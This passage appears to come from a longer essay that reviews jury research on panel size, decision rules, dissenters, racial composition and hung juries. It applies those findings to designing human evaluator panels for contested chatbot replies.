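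Developers face the question of whether a second panel would reach the same verdict, and the result on consistency comes closest to addressing it. Saks and Marti could study consistency only in mock juries, because only those hear the same case many times. They took the most common outcome across all the juries that heard a case and measured how often juries of each size agreed with it. Sampling theory predicts that larger juries will agree with it more often. They did, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, so the results neither confirm the prediction nor show that size makes no difference.

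Jury size has a clearer effect when the jury chooses an amount. In the experiment by Horowitz and Bordens, punitive damages (payments meant to punish the defendant) varied more between juries of six than between juries of twelve. James Davis and colleagues (1997) also found that smaller juries' awards were more variable, and higher on average. The greater variability is expected, because if each jury simply awarded the average of its members' independent preferences, halving the number of jurors would increase the standard deviation of awards by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Averaging alone would not make smaller juries' awards higher, so that result must come from something else in how jurors discuss or combine their figures.

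Smith and Saks, who favour juries of twelve, acknowledge that talkative members take up an even greater share of the discussion in larger juries than in small ones, and that quiet members say even less. But they point out that the most talkative juror still speaks less than all the others combined, and that presiding jurors mostly make suggestions about procedure. They add that dissenters often speak more than their numbers would suggest, because the others ask them to explain themselves. They also cite the psychologist Ivan Steiner's point that each new member brings knowledge but makes the discussion harder to organise, so that beyond some size, which depends on the task, adding another member does more harm than good.

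If panel members vote separately, these findings don't apply, and the only cost of a larger panel is money. If they deliberate, a developer might do better with two panels of six than with one of twelve. Members would have more equal chances to speak, and the developer would learn whether the panels agree. But each panel would be less likely to include anyone from a small group, or to give a dissenter an ally. Having every member write down a reason before the discussion would at least record the views of those who then say nothing. These suggestions are inferences from research on juries.

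### One murder case under three voting rules

When the US Supreme Court allowed split verdicts in 1972, its justices disagreed about whether jurors would keep deliberating once they had enough votes for a verdict. Justice White expected the majority to outvote a minority only after reasoned discussion had stopped changing minds. Justice Douglas expected debate to end as soon as the required number agreed. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, notes that neither could find much research to support his view.

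For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited 828 people from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, formed 69 juries of twelve, and showed them all the same three-hour film of a murder trial. The film re-enacted a real case in which Frank Johnson had fatally stabbed Alan Caldwell outside a bar, hours after Caldwell had threatened him with a razor. Johnson testified that Caldwell had drawn the razor again and run onto the knife, but the medical examiner had found the razor closed in Caldwell's pocket.

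The judge in the film offered four verdicts: first-degree murder, which required premeditation; second-degree murder, which required malice but no premeditation; manslaughter, such as a killing in the heat of passion; and not guilty because of self-defence. A third of the juries needed all twelve members to agree, another third needed at least ten, and the rest needed at least eight. Each juror privately recorded a preferred verdict before the discussion, and the researchers classified every remark that followed. Juries that had not finished by the end of the day had to come back, so the experiment avoided the short time limits of most mock trials.

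Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, reproduces the results.

| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | Not guilty | Hung | Average minutes of deliberation | Average holdouts at a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 103 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 2.9 |

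Under each decision rule, 13 of the 23 juries chose second-degree murder, so the rule had no effect on how often juries reached that verdict. Discussion had a large effect, since only about a quarter of jurors had preferred second-degree murder beforehand, fewer than had favoured manslaughter.

The dispute over the study concerns its six first-degree murder verdicts, all from juries that did not have to be unanimous. The legal experts the researchers consulted thought the evidence could not support this verdict. According to Moss, all six juries also made serious and persistent errors about the judge's definitions. Moss and the researchers take this as evidence that longer discussion under unanimity corrects mistakes.

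There were too few juries to prove that the decision rule affected verdicts. If it had made no difference, all six first-degree murder verdicts would still have fallen among the 46 non-unanimous juries about 8% of the time. The groups also started from different positions, because random assignment had put more supporters of first-degree murder in the ten-vote juries (28% of jurors) than in the unanimous ones (21%). The researchers answered that, among juries starting with at least four such supporters, none of the five unanimous juries returned that verdict, while four of the eleven under the other rules did. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 18% of the time. Devine and colleagues also list several other mock-jury experiments in which the decision rule had no detectable effect on verdicts.

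The recordings show clearer differences in how the juries worked. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington distinguished verdict-driven juries, whose members vote early and then argue for the verdicts they have chosen, from evidence-driven juries, which put off voting and first try to agree on what happened. For the confession joke, a verdict-driven panel would start by asking who accepts it, while an evidence-driven panel would start by working out whom it mocks. Juries that did not need unanimity voted sooner and were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven. Their large factions also gained members faster, and people in small factions spoke less.

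In the unanimous juries, much of the useful work happened after eight members already agreed. At that stage, jurors made 27% of their requests for further instructions and 25% of their spoken corrections of errors, and held 34% of their discussion of reasonable doubt. More than 30% of these juries did not end with the verdict that the eight had supported. An eight-vote rule could have ended deliberation before any of this happened. Moss concludes that Douglas's prediction was more accurate than White's.

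Saltzburg doubts that the experiment tested their disagreement fairly. Nearly all of the jurors seem to have served before, so they probably knew that American juries are normally unanimous. When the researchers told them without explanation that eight or ten votes would do, the jurors may have thought they should stop once they had that many. Saltzburg suggests telling jurors that they must hear and consider everyone's views before returning a verdict, even if they already have the votes. The experiment did not include such an instruction, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of not telling jurors when to stop. A developer could give the same instruction to a panel that decides by eight votes, to keep it from ignoring the other four evaluators. The instruction would be easy to add, but its effect on evaluators would need testing.

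Saltzburg also rejects the idea that second-degree murder was the correct verdict. The real jury had chosen it, and the people who made the film apparently knew that, which may have influenced their performances. Saltzburg thinks a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four verdicts on the evidence shown. Second-degree murder lies between first-degree murder and manslaughter, so unanimous juries may have settled on it as a compromise. Experts used to seeing such compromises may have come to regard them as correct.

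This objection matters a great deal for contested outputs, where informed people can defend more than one verdict. If the rating form offers "acceptable", "acceptable with a warning" and "unacceptable", a panel that has to be unanimous may choose the warning even if few of its members think it is the best answer. The developer might then mistake the unanimous verdict for a shared view. Recording each member's first choice before the discussion, as the Massachusetts researchers did, would show that the verdict was a compromise.

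The members' confidence would not help much in judging their verdicts. Jurors who did not need unanimity rated their deliberations as less careful and serious than jurors who needed it did. Yet the juries that needed ten votes were the most confident in their verdicts, and they returned five of the six disputed convictions for first-degree murder.

### From first votes to group verdicts

In 1973, James Davis introduced the social decision scheme to describe how discussion turns jurors' initial votes into a group verdict. A scheme is a table that gives the probability of each group verdict for every possible initial split. This example table uses invented numbers for a six-person jury that must be unanimous.

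| First vote (guilty–not guilty) | Convicts | Acquits | Hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 4–2 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 3–3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2–4 | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| 1–5 | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0–6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

To predict how often such juries will convict, a researcher multiplies the chance of each initial split by the chance that it leads to a conviction, and adds up the results:

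P(convict) = Σ C(6, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(6 − r) × d(r), with r running from 0 to 6

Here p is the share of jurors who favour conviction before the discussion, r is the number who do so on a particular jury, and d(r) is the entry in the "Convicts" column for that split. If p is 0.5, the juries convict 33% of the time, acquit 54% and hang 13%. A researcher can test which of several schemes, such as one in which the majority always wins, best predicts the verdicts of the experimental juries.

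The invented table has a built-in bias towards acquittal. Four jurors who favour conviction win 65% of the time, compared with 85% for four who favour acquittal. Experiments have found a bias in the same direction, known as the leniency asymmetry. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, reviewed and combined the early mock-jury research. They concluded that a faction favouring acquittal tends to have a better chance of winning than an equally large faction favouring conviction.

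The standard of proof may explain why jurors who favour acquittal have an advantage. They only have to persuade the others that there is a reasonable doubt, while jurors who favour conviction have to remove every such doubt. If so, the advantage should disappear under the preponderance of the evidence, the standard used in most civil cases, where jurors decide only which side is more likely to be right.

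MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, tested whether the reasonable-doubt standard causes the leniency asymmetry. The 321 participants judged a simulated car-theft trial, some under the reasonable-doubt standard and others under the civil one. Individuals convicted more often under the civil standard, so the instruction did affect their judgment. The groups showed the asymmetry, but the analysis did not support the reasonable-doubt standard as its cause. An experiment of this size cannot rule that explanation out.

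Studies of real juries at first seemed to show that the asymmetry existed only in the laboratory. *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, which examined 79 criminal trials in Indiana, found no evidence of a leniency bias. In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, Kerr and MacCoun (2012) argued that the way such field studies coded their data tended to hide the asymmetry. When they corrected the coding in three field studies, they found the asymmetry again, though it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggested that the evidence is usually more one-sided in real trials than in experiments, whose designers tend to choose close cases. They still linked the effect to the standard of proof, since if real juries showed no leniency at all, there would be reason to doubt that they apply that standard.

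A panel judging the confession joke has no presumption of innocence, so the courtroom evidence does not predict which side will have the advantage. The rubric might give one side an advantage. If members must block a reply unless they are sure it is harmless, the objectors only have to raise a doubt, but if members must release it unless they can identify a clear harm, the objectors have the harder task. A developer could measure the effect by giving evenly split panels one instruction or the other and recording which side wins. This would produce a social decision scheme for the developer's own panels, which would be better evidence than mock-jury results.

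Discussion may also create a bias that was absent from members' separate votes. MacCoun's experiment included photographs that made the defendant look attractive or unattractive. The photographs had no detectable effect on individuals' verdicts before discussion, but groups were less likely to convict the attractive defendant. Other researchers had predicted that deliberation would weaken the influence of such irrelevant details. A developer who tests raters only individually could therefore miss a bias that appears once they talk.

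### Scores before and after discussion

Many evaluator juries score a reply on a scale instead of voting to accept or reject it. The closest courtroom equivalent is deciding how severely to punish a defendant. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied this with mock juries that considered punitive damages. They compared the juries' decisions with the jurors' judgments before deliberation, both on a scale of punishment severity and in dollars.

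Deliberation pushed the ratings towards the ends of the scale. A jury's rating tended to be higher than the median of its jurors' initial ratings when those were high, and lower when they were low. Dollar awards mostly went up. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Discussion made the awards even less predictable than individual jurors' figures had been.

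This result is consistent with the finding that awards vary less between juries of twelve than between juries of six. Juries of both sizes had deliberated, so that comparison shows the effect of adding members, while Sunstein and colleagues measured the effect of discussion itself. Together, the results suggest that a developer who wants stable scores should add raters but should not expect discussion among them to increase stability.

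They also show that discussion favours the lenient side in criminal mock trials but the severe side in decisions about punitive awards. Neither result can be applied directly to a panel of evaluators, because the way it leans probably depends on the question and on which arguments are easiest to make.

The shift in ratings would affect some decisions more than others. For example, six people might separately score two replies for disrespect on a scale from 0 to 8, giving medians of 6 and 2, and discussion might then move the medians to 7 and 1. A developer who blocks every reply scoring above 4 would make the same decisions either way, but one who blocks only replies scoring 7 or more would now block the first reply, even if nobody had learned anything new about it. The shift could also distort comparisons between model versions. If separate raters scored the old version and a deliberating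 panel scored the new one, the new version would seem to produce more extreme replies even if nothing about it had changed.

Jurors have extra trouble with dollar awards because the scale has no upper limit and no agreed reference points. Two jurors may both think a company's conduct deserves 6 out of 8, but one may take that to mean $100,000 and the other $10 million. Evaluation forms have the same weakness if raters must estimate how many times worse a reply is than an average one, or how much money it could cost a user. A short scale with a written example at each level makes raters less likely to turn the same opinion into very different numbers. This advantage is inferred from jury research, but a developer could easily test it.

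For a contested output, the safest procedure is to collect every member's score before any discussion and use the median as the panel's result. If the members then discuss the output, perhaps because some misread the request, they can score it again in private, and the developer should keep both sets of scores. The difference between the two medians measures how far the discussion moved the panel. If the median moved a long way and nobody corrected a factual error, the first median is the better estimate of what the members thought.

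## Mock-jury experiments on dissenters and mixed juries

Scores from before and after a discussion show how far a panel moved, but not why. Suppose five of six raters accept the confession joke and the sixth, a practising Catholic, objects. If the sixth rater later switches to "acceptable", that rater may have been persuaded by a good argument, or may have yielded only in public after growing tired of disagreeing alone.

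### A lone dissenter and the effect of an ally

The psychologist Solomon Asch designed the best-known test of public yielding, reported in *Studies of independence and conformity* (1956). He seated one real participant among actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The participant answered near the end. In twelve of the eighteen rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants, all male students, went along with the actors about 37% of the time in those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave way.

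In one variation, participants heard the actors' answers but wrote down their own. Yielding fell by about two thirds, so most of it had been public agreement with answers that participants privately thought were wrong. The yielding that remained suggests that some participants had begun to doubt what they saw.

Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found conformity when they placed one participant among five actors, the same split as in a jury divided five to one. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned money for correct answers. When the group discussed political statements instead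 of lines, participants conformed 38% of the time. This last result is the most relevant to contested outputs because participants also gave way on questions without a right answer.

Asch's participants conformed about a quarter as often when one actor gave the correct answer as when all the actors gave the same wrong one. They conformed less even when the dissenting actor gave a different wrong answer, apparently because the actors were no longer unanimous.

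Dissent seems to work differently on matters of opinion. In *Social Support, Dissent and Conformity*, Vernon Allen and John Levine (1968) found that any dissenter reduced conformity on questions of fact, but only a dissenter who shared the participant's view reduced it on questions of opinion. In the confession joke example, a practising Catholic who finds the reply disrespectful may therefore get little support from a former Catholic who finds it too gentle on the Church. Both would mark it "unacceptable", so a developer who looked only at the votes would think that each had an ally.

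### Why five to one differs from ten to two

In *Williams v. Florida*, the Supreme Court considered whether dissenters would be more vulnerable on a jury of six than on a jury of twelve. It concluded that their vulnerability depends on the proportion of jurors on the other side, so one dissenter in six would be as secure as two in twelve.

The Court cited four works for this, but the passages that Smith and Saks reprint from three of them support the opposite conclusion. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel wrote in *The American Jury* (1966) that jurors who hold out to the end seem to need companions at the start. According to a 1968 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, pressure works best on a single dissenter and weakens rapidly as more people join the dissent. In an earlier report, Asch found a unanimous majority of three "far more effective than a majority of 8 containing 1 dissenter".

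Asch's comparison comes close to a direct test of the Court's claim. A participant facing three opponents was one of four people, or 25%. A participant with one ally among eight others belonged to a minority of two in nine, or 22%. The proportions are almost the same, but the second participant was much more independent. In their brief for Hamed Kian, Calabresi and colleagues repeat the charge that the Court misread the research.

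The two juries also differ in how often a dissenter has an ally. If one person in six in the population objects to a reply, then among random panels with at least one objector, 60% of panels of six have only one, compared with 30% of panels of twelve.

If allies help dissenters resist, larger juries should hang more often, and a meta-analysis by Saks and Marti found that they do. But it compared juries by size, so something other than allies might explain the difference. *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* (1980), a mock-jury experiment, examined minorities directly and found that juries with at least two dissenters were more likely to hang. However, Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, cites an experiment by Kerr and MacCoun as finding few differences in how juries of six and twelve deliberate.

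A minority of jurors can hang a jury more easily than it can persuade the majority. Limon and Boster (2001) studied what helps a minority persuade by varying its size and the quality of its arguments. *The Impact of Varying Argument Quality and Minority Size on Minority Influence* (Limon, 2000) examines the same two factors. According to Smith and Saks, large minorities were more influential than small ones. A sound objection from one evaluator may therefore have less effect than the same objection from three, even though repeating it adds no information. Collecting written reasons and showing each distinct reason once would reduce this advantage, though these experiments did not test that approach.

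The side a minority takes can matter as well as its size. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux split six-person mock juries four to two over a civil lawsuit. Both the verdicts and the jurors' attitudes moved towards the faction that thought the defendant was not liable, which resembles the leniency asymmetry in criminal cases. Hutson-Comeaux measured attitudes individually before and after the discussion, and the shift suggests that jurors were persuaded and did not merely give in.

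Dissenters may be more persuasive when they stand up to pressure. Baron, in *No guts, no glory*, gave people the transcript of a jury in which four members argued for conviction and two for acquittal. In two studies, readers found the minority more persuasive when the majority had harassed it. Baron attributes this to courage, which readers may take as a sign that the dissenters mean what they say. Evaluators who vote anonymously cannot send that signal, but they avoid the harassment. For most developers, avoiding harassment will matter more than losing the signal, especially if raters are likely to include people from a group that the output mocks.

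### Whether a mistaken dissenter can help

A dissenter who never wins a vote may still make the others think harder. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who began by studying mock juries, argued that people who disagree with a majority tend to consider only whether the majority is right, while people who hear a minority disagree look at the question again and may notice things that neither side has mentioned.

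In *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, Nemeth and Joel Wachtler (1983) asked groups of six to look for a simple figure hidden in more complicated drawings. Actors in each group claimed to see it in drawings where it was hard to find. When four of the six were actors, the participants tended to copy their answers. When only two were actors, participants copied them less. They also found more correct answers that nobody had suggested, whether or not the actors were right.

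Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) got a similar result with a task that required discussion. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, they asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, which favored the wrong candidates until the group combined it. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

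In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really held the minority view stimulated more original thinking than one who had been told to argue for it. A developer who wants the benefits of dissent should therefore recruit people who disagree, rather than just asking one rater to object.

The hidden-figure and job-candidate tasks both had correct answers, so the experiments show that dissent can help a group find a correct answer. For the confession joke, the equivalent of finding the answer would be noticing a relevant consideration, such as that the punchline mocks the diocese and not the penitent. Two people who notice this may still disagree about whether the joke is acceptable.

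Dissent may also have effects that a final vote does not record. In *Minority Influence* (1994), which combined 97 studies, Wendy Wood and colleagues found that minorities had the most effect on private answers to questions only indirectly related to what they had argued for. They had less effect on direct answers and on what people said in public. So a public vote can include people who went along with the majority without being persuaded, and miss people whom the minority persuaded. After a discussion, a developer could ask each rater privately for a verdict on the joke and on a few similar jokes the panel did not discuss. A rater who calls the joke acceptable in the room but rejects it in private has yielded, while one who keeps the same verdict on it but judges the similar jokes differently has probably learned something.

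### Racially mixed juries

Records of real trials show that juries with different racial compositions convict at different rates, but not how they deliberate. Sommers studied deliberation in an experiment with 29 six-person mock juries in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white members and two Black members. Sommers chose two because a single Black juror might have been in the position of Asch's lone participant. Most of the jurors had come to the county courthouse for jury duty, and the rest had answered newspaper advertisements.

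The jurors watched a 30-minute summary of a real trial in which prosecutors accused a Black man of sexually assaulting two white victims. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face, though one described a scar similar to the defendant's. Hair and semen from the scene were consistent with the defendant's but were not a conclusive match, and the defence criticised the laboratory's methods. Each juror recorded a private verdict, and then the juries had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Coders who did not know the hypotheses about race scored videotapes of the discussions, using a list of 46 facts about the case.

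| Average per jury, unless stated | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Juries in which a member objected to the mention of racism | 2 of the 9 that mentioned it | 5 of the 5 that mentioned it |

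The mixed juries made about one error every twelve minutes, compared with one every five minutes in the all-white juries. The difference in deliberation time was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). It became significant (p = 0.03) once Sommers allowed for the mixed juries having started closer to agreement, which usually shortens discussion. All the other differences in the table were significant.

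Much of the improvement came from white jurors, who behaved differently in mixed juries than white jurors did in all-white ones. They raised an average of 5.3 new facts each in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-white ones, and made 0.7 errors instead of 1.2. Black jurors raised 4.7 facts each, which was not significantly different from either group of white jurors. A common explanation for such results is that Black jurors contribute knowledge that white jurors lack. This fits only part of the evidence, which is that Black jurors raised more race-related issues than white jurors in all-white groups did.

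Some of the change occurred before anyone had discussed the case. Jurors could see who else was on their jury from the start, and 50.5% of white jurors on all-white juries privately voted guilty, compared with 33.8% of white jurors and 23.3% of Black jurors on mixed juries. In total, 30.7% of jurors on mixed juries voted guilty, about 20 percentage points less than on all-white juries. If white jurors on mixed juries had voted like those on all-white juries, the gap would have been about 8 points. The other 12 points came from white jurors voting guilty less often on mixed juries, apparently because of the jury's racial makeup.

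Sommers suggests that having Black jurors present reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice and made them follow the evidence more carefully. The experiment did not measure this motive, and white jurors may also have wanted the approval of the people they were about to talk to. Another result gives the first explanation some indirect support. Half of the juries had answered questions about racism before the trial, and their members were less likely to vote guilty (34%) than members who had answered neutral questions (47%). But the questions did not affect the number of facts or errors in the discussion, so a reminder about prejudice may change votes without making people more careful.

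The experiment provides little evidence about verdicts. Sixteen juries acquitted, twelve failed to agree within the hour, and only one, which was all white, convicted. A lower rate of guilty votes also does not prove better judgment, since nobody can tell from a 30-minute video which verdict was correct. The counts of facts and errors are stronger evidence of quality, but they come from one case in one county, with a Black defendant and white victims. Sommers did not test juries with one Black member, all-Black juries or a white defendant, and notes that Black jurors in the study tended to be in the majority when the jury voted. A mixed panel whose minority members are outvoted could behave differently.

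Follow-up research supports the idea that people prepare more carefully for a mixed group. In *Cognitive effects of racial diversity* (2008), Sommers and two colleagues found that white participants who expected to discuss a race-related topic with a racially mixed group understood the background reading better than those who expected an all-white group. The evidence that diverse groups perform better in general is much weaker. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) combined 615 reports on work teams and found that demographic diversity had a positive but negligible correlation with performance, below 0.1. Work teams differ from juries in many ways, but this finding is a good reason not to expect a mixed panel to make fewer errors on every kind of output.

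Evaluators who work alone at home do not see one another, so recruiting a mixed panel would not by itself reproduce what happened in Michigan. A developer could tell raters who else is on the panel and that the others will read their reasons. This might make them check facts more carefully, such as whether a reply describes confession accurately. But if the panel is meant to represent users, the same information could do harm, because a rater who would normally laugh at the joke may reject it on learning that two practising Catholics will see the answer. In that case, raters should record their own verdicts before they learn anything about the rest of the panel.

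### How well demographics predict a vote

In the Michigan data, a juror's race was a weak predictor of that juror's vote. Before the discussion, 23.3% of Black jurors voted guilty, compared with 44.1% of white jurors, but race accounted for only about 2% of the variation in individual votes. Guessing "not guilty" for every juror would have been right 59% of the time. Knowing each juror's race would not have improved the guesses, because most jurors of both races voted not guilty.

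*Racial Bias in Mock Juror Decision-Making* (Tara Mitchell and colleagues, 2005) combined 34 studies and found that mock jurors were slightly harsher towards defendants of another race, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Predictors of Jury Decision Making in Criminal and Civil Cases* (Steven Penrod, 1990) tested how well the backgrounds and attitudes of 367 jurors predicted their verdicts in four simulated cases. Together, these traits accounted for 5% to 16% of the variation in verdicts, depending on the case, and a trait that helped predict verdicts in one case was often useless in another.

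The review by Devine and colleagues helps to explain why. They found little evidence that a defendant's race affected verdicts on its own. It mattered more in combination with the jurors' race, and several studies of social class suggested a similar preference for defendants who resembled the jury. Their list of factors with consistent effects also includes the strength of the evidence, the defendant's criminal record, jurors' attitudes, and authoritarianism, a personality trait that involves deference to authority and harshness towards rule-breakers. A demographic trait is most useful as a rough guide to attitudes and experiences that bear on the particular case.

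A jury's composition can matter even when it only weakly predicts individual votes, because small differences between individuals grow when people vote in groups. If each of six jurors independently favoured conviction with the 50.5% probability seen in the all-white groups, 35% of juries would start with a majority of at least four for conviction. At the 30.7% seen in the mixed groups, only 8% would. A gap of 20 percentage points between individuals would make such a majority more than four times as common.

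For the confession joke, a developer would probably learn more by asking potential raters whether they go to confession and what they think of jokes about religion than by recording their age, sex and ethnicity. The second question is risky because a developer who chooses raters by their opinions can choose the verdict. To avoid this, the developer could first survey the chatbot's users and match the panel to the results, while including at least two people with each of the main objections. Demographic quotas are still useful for finding groups whose concerns the developer has not thought to ask about.

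## Records and recordings of real juries

Each real jury hears a different case, so a difference between their verdicts may come from the jurors or from the evidence. Researchers have still learned a lot by questioning jurors after trials, comparing court records and, in one Arizona county, filming deliberations.

### What the first vote predicts

For *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges in about 3,500 trials what verdict they would have reached without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, and the jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. To find out why they differed, Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed each jury's first vote. According to Devine and colleagues, the jury's final verdict was the one the majority favoured on that vote more than nine times in ten.

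Kalven and Zeisel concluded that discussion rarely changes the result, and compared it to the solution that develops a photograph, which only brings out a picture already there. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, object that juries often talk at length before anyone calls a vote. Suppose seven of twelve jurors privately favour acquittal before discussion begins, two hours of argument win over five of them, the first vote is ten to two for conviction, and the jury then convicts. An interviewer who asks only about the first vote and the verdict will record that the initial majority prevailed, and will miss that discussion had already reversed it. Jurors may also misremember the first vote once they know how the case ended.

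The Massachusetts experiment with the filmed murder trial avoided this problem because its jurors wrote down a verdict before they spoke. In 13 of the 69 juries (19%), the outcome differed from the verdict the initial majority had favoured. That is about twice the rate of reversals in Kalven and Zeisel's interviews. However, the Massachusetts jurors had four verdicts to choose from, which gave discussion more room to change the outcome than a choice between guilty and not guilty would.

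Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002) collected newer figures for *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* by giving questionnaires to judges, lawyers and jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona. Of the juries that leaned towards acquittal on the first vote, 87% still leaned that way on the last. For juries that first leaned towards conviction, the figure was 89%. But of 54 juries that began about evenly split, 43 had moved to one side by the end. Nearly a quarter of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation.

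More than half of the juries that reached a verdict had started with at least 83% of their members on one side. The high success rate of initial majorities therefore comes largely from juries that were close to agreement from the start.

For an evaluator jury, this suggests saving discussion for outputs on which the members' separate votes are close. A panel that splits eleven to one on the confession joke will probably reach the verdict its majority already favored, so discussion would cost money without changing the result. A panel that splits six to six could reach either verdict, and a second panel with the same split might reach the opposite one. Discussion therefore has the most influence when votes are close, but its result is then also the least reliable guide to what users think. This is an inference from criminal trials, but a developer could test it by giving the same divisive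 replies to several panels.

### Whether one stubborn juror is to blame

Some commentators blame hung juries on a single eccentric or obstinate member, and argue that verdicts should therefore not have to be unanimous. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues first checked how often juries hang, and found an average rate of 6.2% for felony trials in 30 large counties between 1996 and 1998. But some courts counted a jury as hung if it failed to agree on at least one charge, and others only if it failed to agree on the most serious charge or on all charges.

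The rate of hung juries can depend heavily on how "hung" is defined. *Why Do Hung Juries Hang?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2004) reports on 382 trials in four courts, where 46 juries, or 12%, hung on at least one charge. A developer whose rubric has several criteria needs to choose a definition before comparing panels, since a panel that agrees on four criteria and splits on the fifth is hung if a split on any criterion counts, but not if the panel must split on all of them.

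Hannaford-Agor and colleagues knew the final vote of 43 hung juries. They counted 18 that ended with one or two holdouts, about half of which had just one. They counted the other 25, or 58%, as ending with at least three. Kalven and Zeisel had found the same proportions decades earlier. The 58% is slightly high. Three Maricopa County juries with one or two holdouts were left out of the group of 18 because juries there can have eight members. Moving them into that group would lower the figure to just over half. Even if all three had a lone holdout, lone holdouts would account for fewer than three in ten hung juries. At a hung-jury rate of 6.2%, that is less than 2% of trials.

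Most hung juries were divided from the start. Of the 29 whose first votes were available, only five began with a large majority on one side. Some jurors who ended as lone holdouts may have started with allies who later gave way, as Kalven and Zeisel suspected.

A looser decision rule would prevent only some hung juries. Diamond and colleagues calculate that the hung-jury rate would fall from 6.2% to about 3.6% if ten votes out of twelve were enough and nothing else about deliberation changed. Kalven and Zeisel's records show a similar gap, with 5.6% of juries hanging where the law required unanimity and 3.1% where it allowed majority verdicts.

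Hannaford-Agor and colleagues then looked for the causes of each deadlock by comparing the explanations of judges and lawyers with the jurors' answers. They identified a main cause for 43 of the 46 juries.

| Main cause of deadlock | Juries |
|---|---|
| Weak or evenly balanced evidence | 27 |
| Doubts about police testimony | 7 |
| Concern that the law or the outcome was unfair | 7 |
| Complexity of the case | 2 |
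| Personal conflict in the jury room | 0 |

Personal conflict contributed to 13 deadlocks but was never the main cause. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, and no second person independently classified the cases. A member of the same team gives conflict more weight in the National Center for State Courts' *Hung Juries*, which lists the three most important factors as ambiguous evidence, poor group dynamics, and attitudes about fairness.

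Conflict is hard to interpret because it can result from a deadlock as well as cause one. Members of hung juries rated the statement that their jury included unreasonable people at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.6 on juries that reached a verdict. The holdouts also complained that the other jurors were unreasonable. After failing for hours to persuade someone, people may well conclude that the other person is unreasonable, regardless of who is right.

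A developer whose panel cannot agree should therefore check the output and the rubric before looking for a difficult rater. For the confession joke, missing context might play the role that weak evidence plays in a trial. If the panel has all the context it needs and still splits seven to five, the split probably reflects real disagreement about the output, and replacing a rater would only hide it.

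Urging a deadlocked panel to try again may not help. When a jury reports trouble reaching a verdict, a US judge can give an *Allen* charge, an instruction named after an 1896 case that asks jurors in the minority to reconsider in light of the majority's view. Judges gave the charge in 20 of the trials studied and gave no help in 16 others, and half of the juries in each group reached a verdict. This does not prove that the charge is useless, because the numbers are small and judges may have used it with the most difficult juries. For a contested output, however, getting a verdict this way would be worse than getting none, because the charge gives the minority no new reason to change its view except that it is outnumbered.

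### Unanimous verdicts and private disagreement

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also asked jurors what verdict they would have chosen alone. Although 87% of the juries had agreed on every charge, 12.9% of jurors said they would have reached a different verdict, and another 7.7% were undecided. Roughly half of the juries had at least one member who did not fully support the result (the report gives both 46% and 54%).

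Some of this may be confusion, since some jurors may have been thinking of a different charge or of their opinion before deliberation. About one in eight skipped the question. Jurors can also have good reason to vote against their own preference, for example if they dislike a law but accept that it applies. Still, a unanimous verdict evidently does not mean that all twelve jurors hold the same opinion.

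Jurors who hung a jury had been more certain on the first vote than those who disagreed privately but went along. They also found the police less believable and thought the defence had a stronger case. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, race, education, income or religiosity.

### Fifty filmed deliberations

Questionnaires depend on what jurors remember and are willing to admit. Better evidence became available between 1998 and 2001, when the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film civil trials and the deliberations that followed. The court wanted to test a reform that allowed jurors to discuss the evidence during breaks in a trial. Diamond and colleagues used the recordings to study how juries behave when they do not have to be unanimous. Their 50 juries, all from Pima County, had eight members each, six of whom had to agree. About half of the cases involved road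 accidents.

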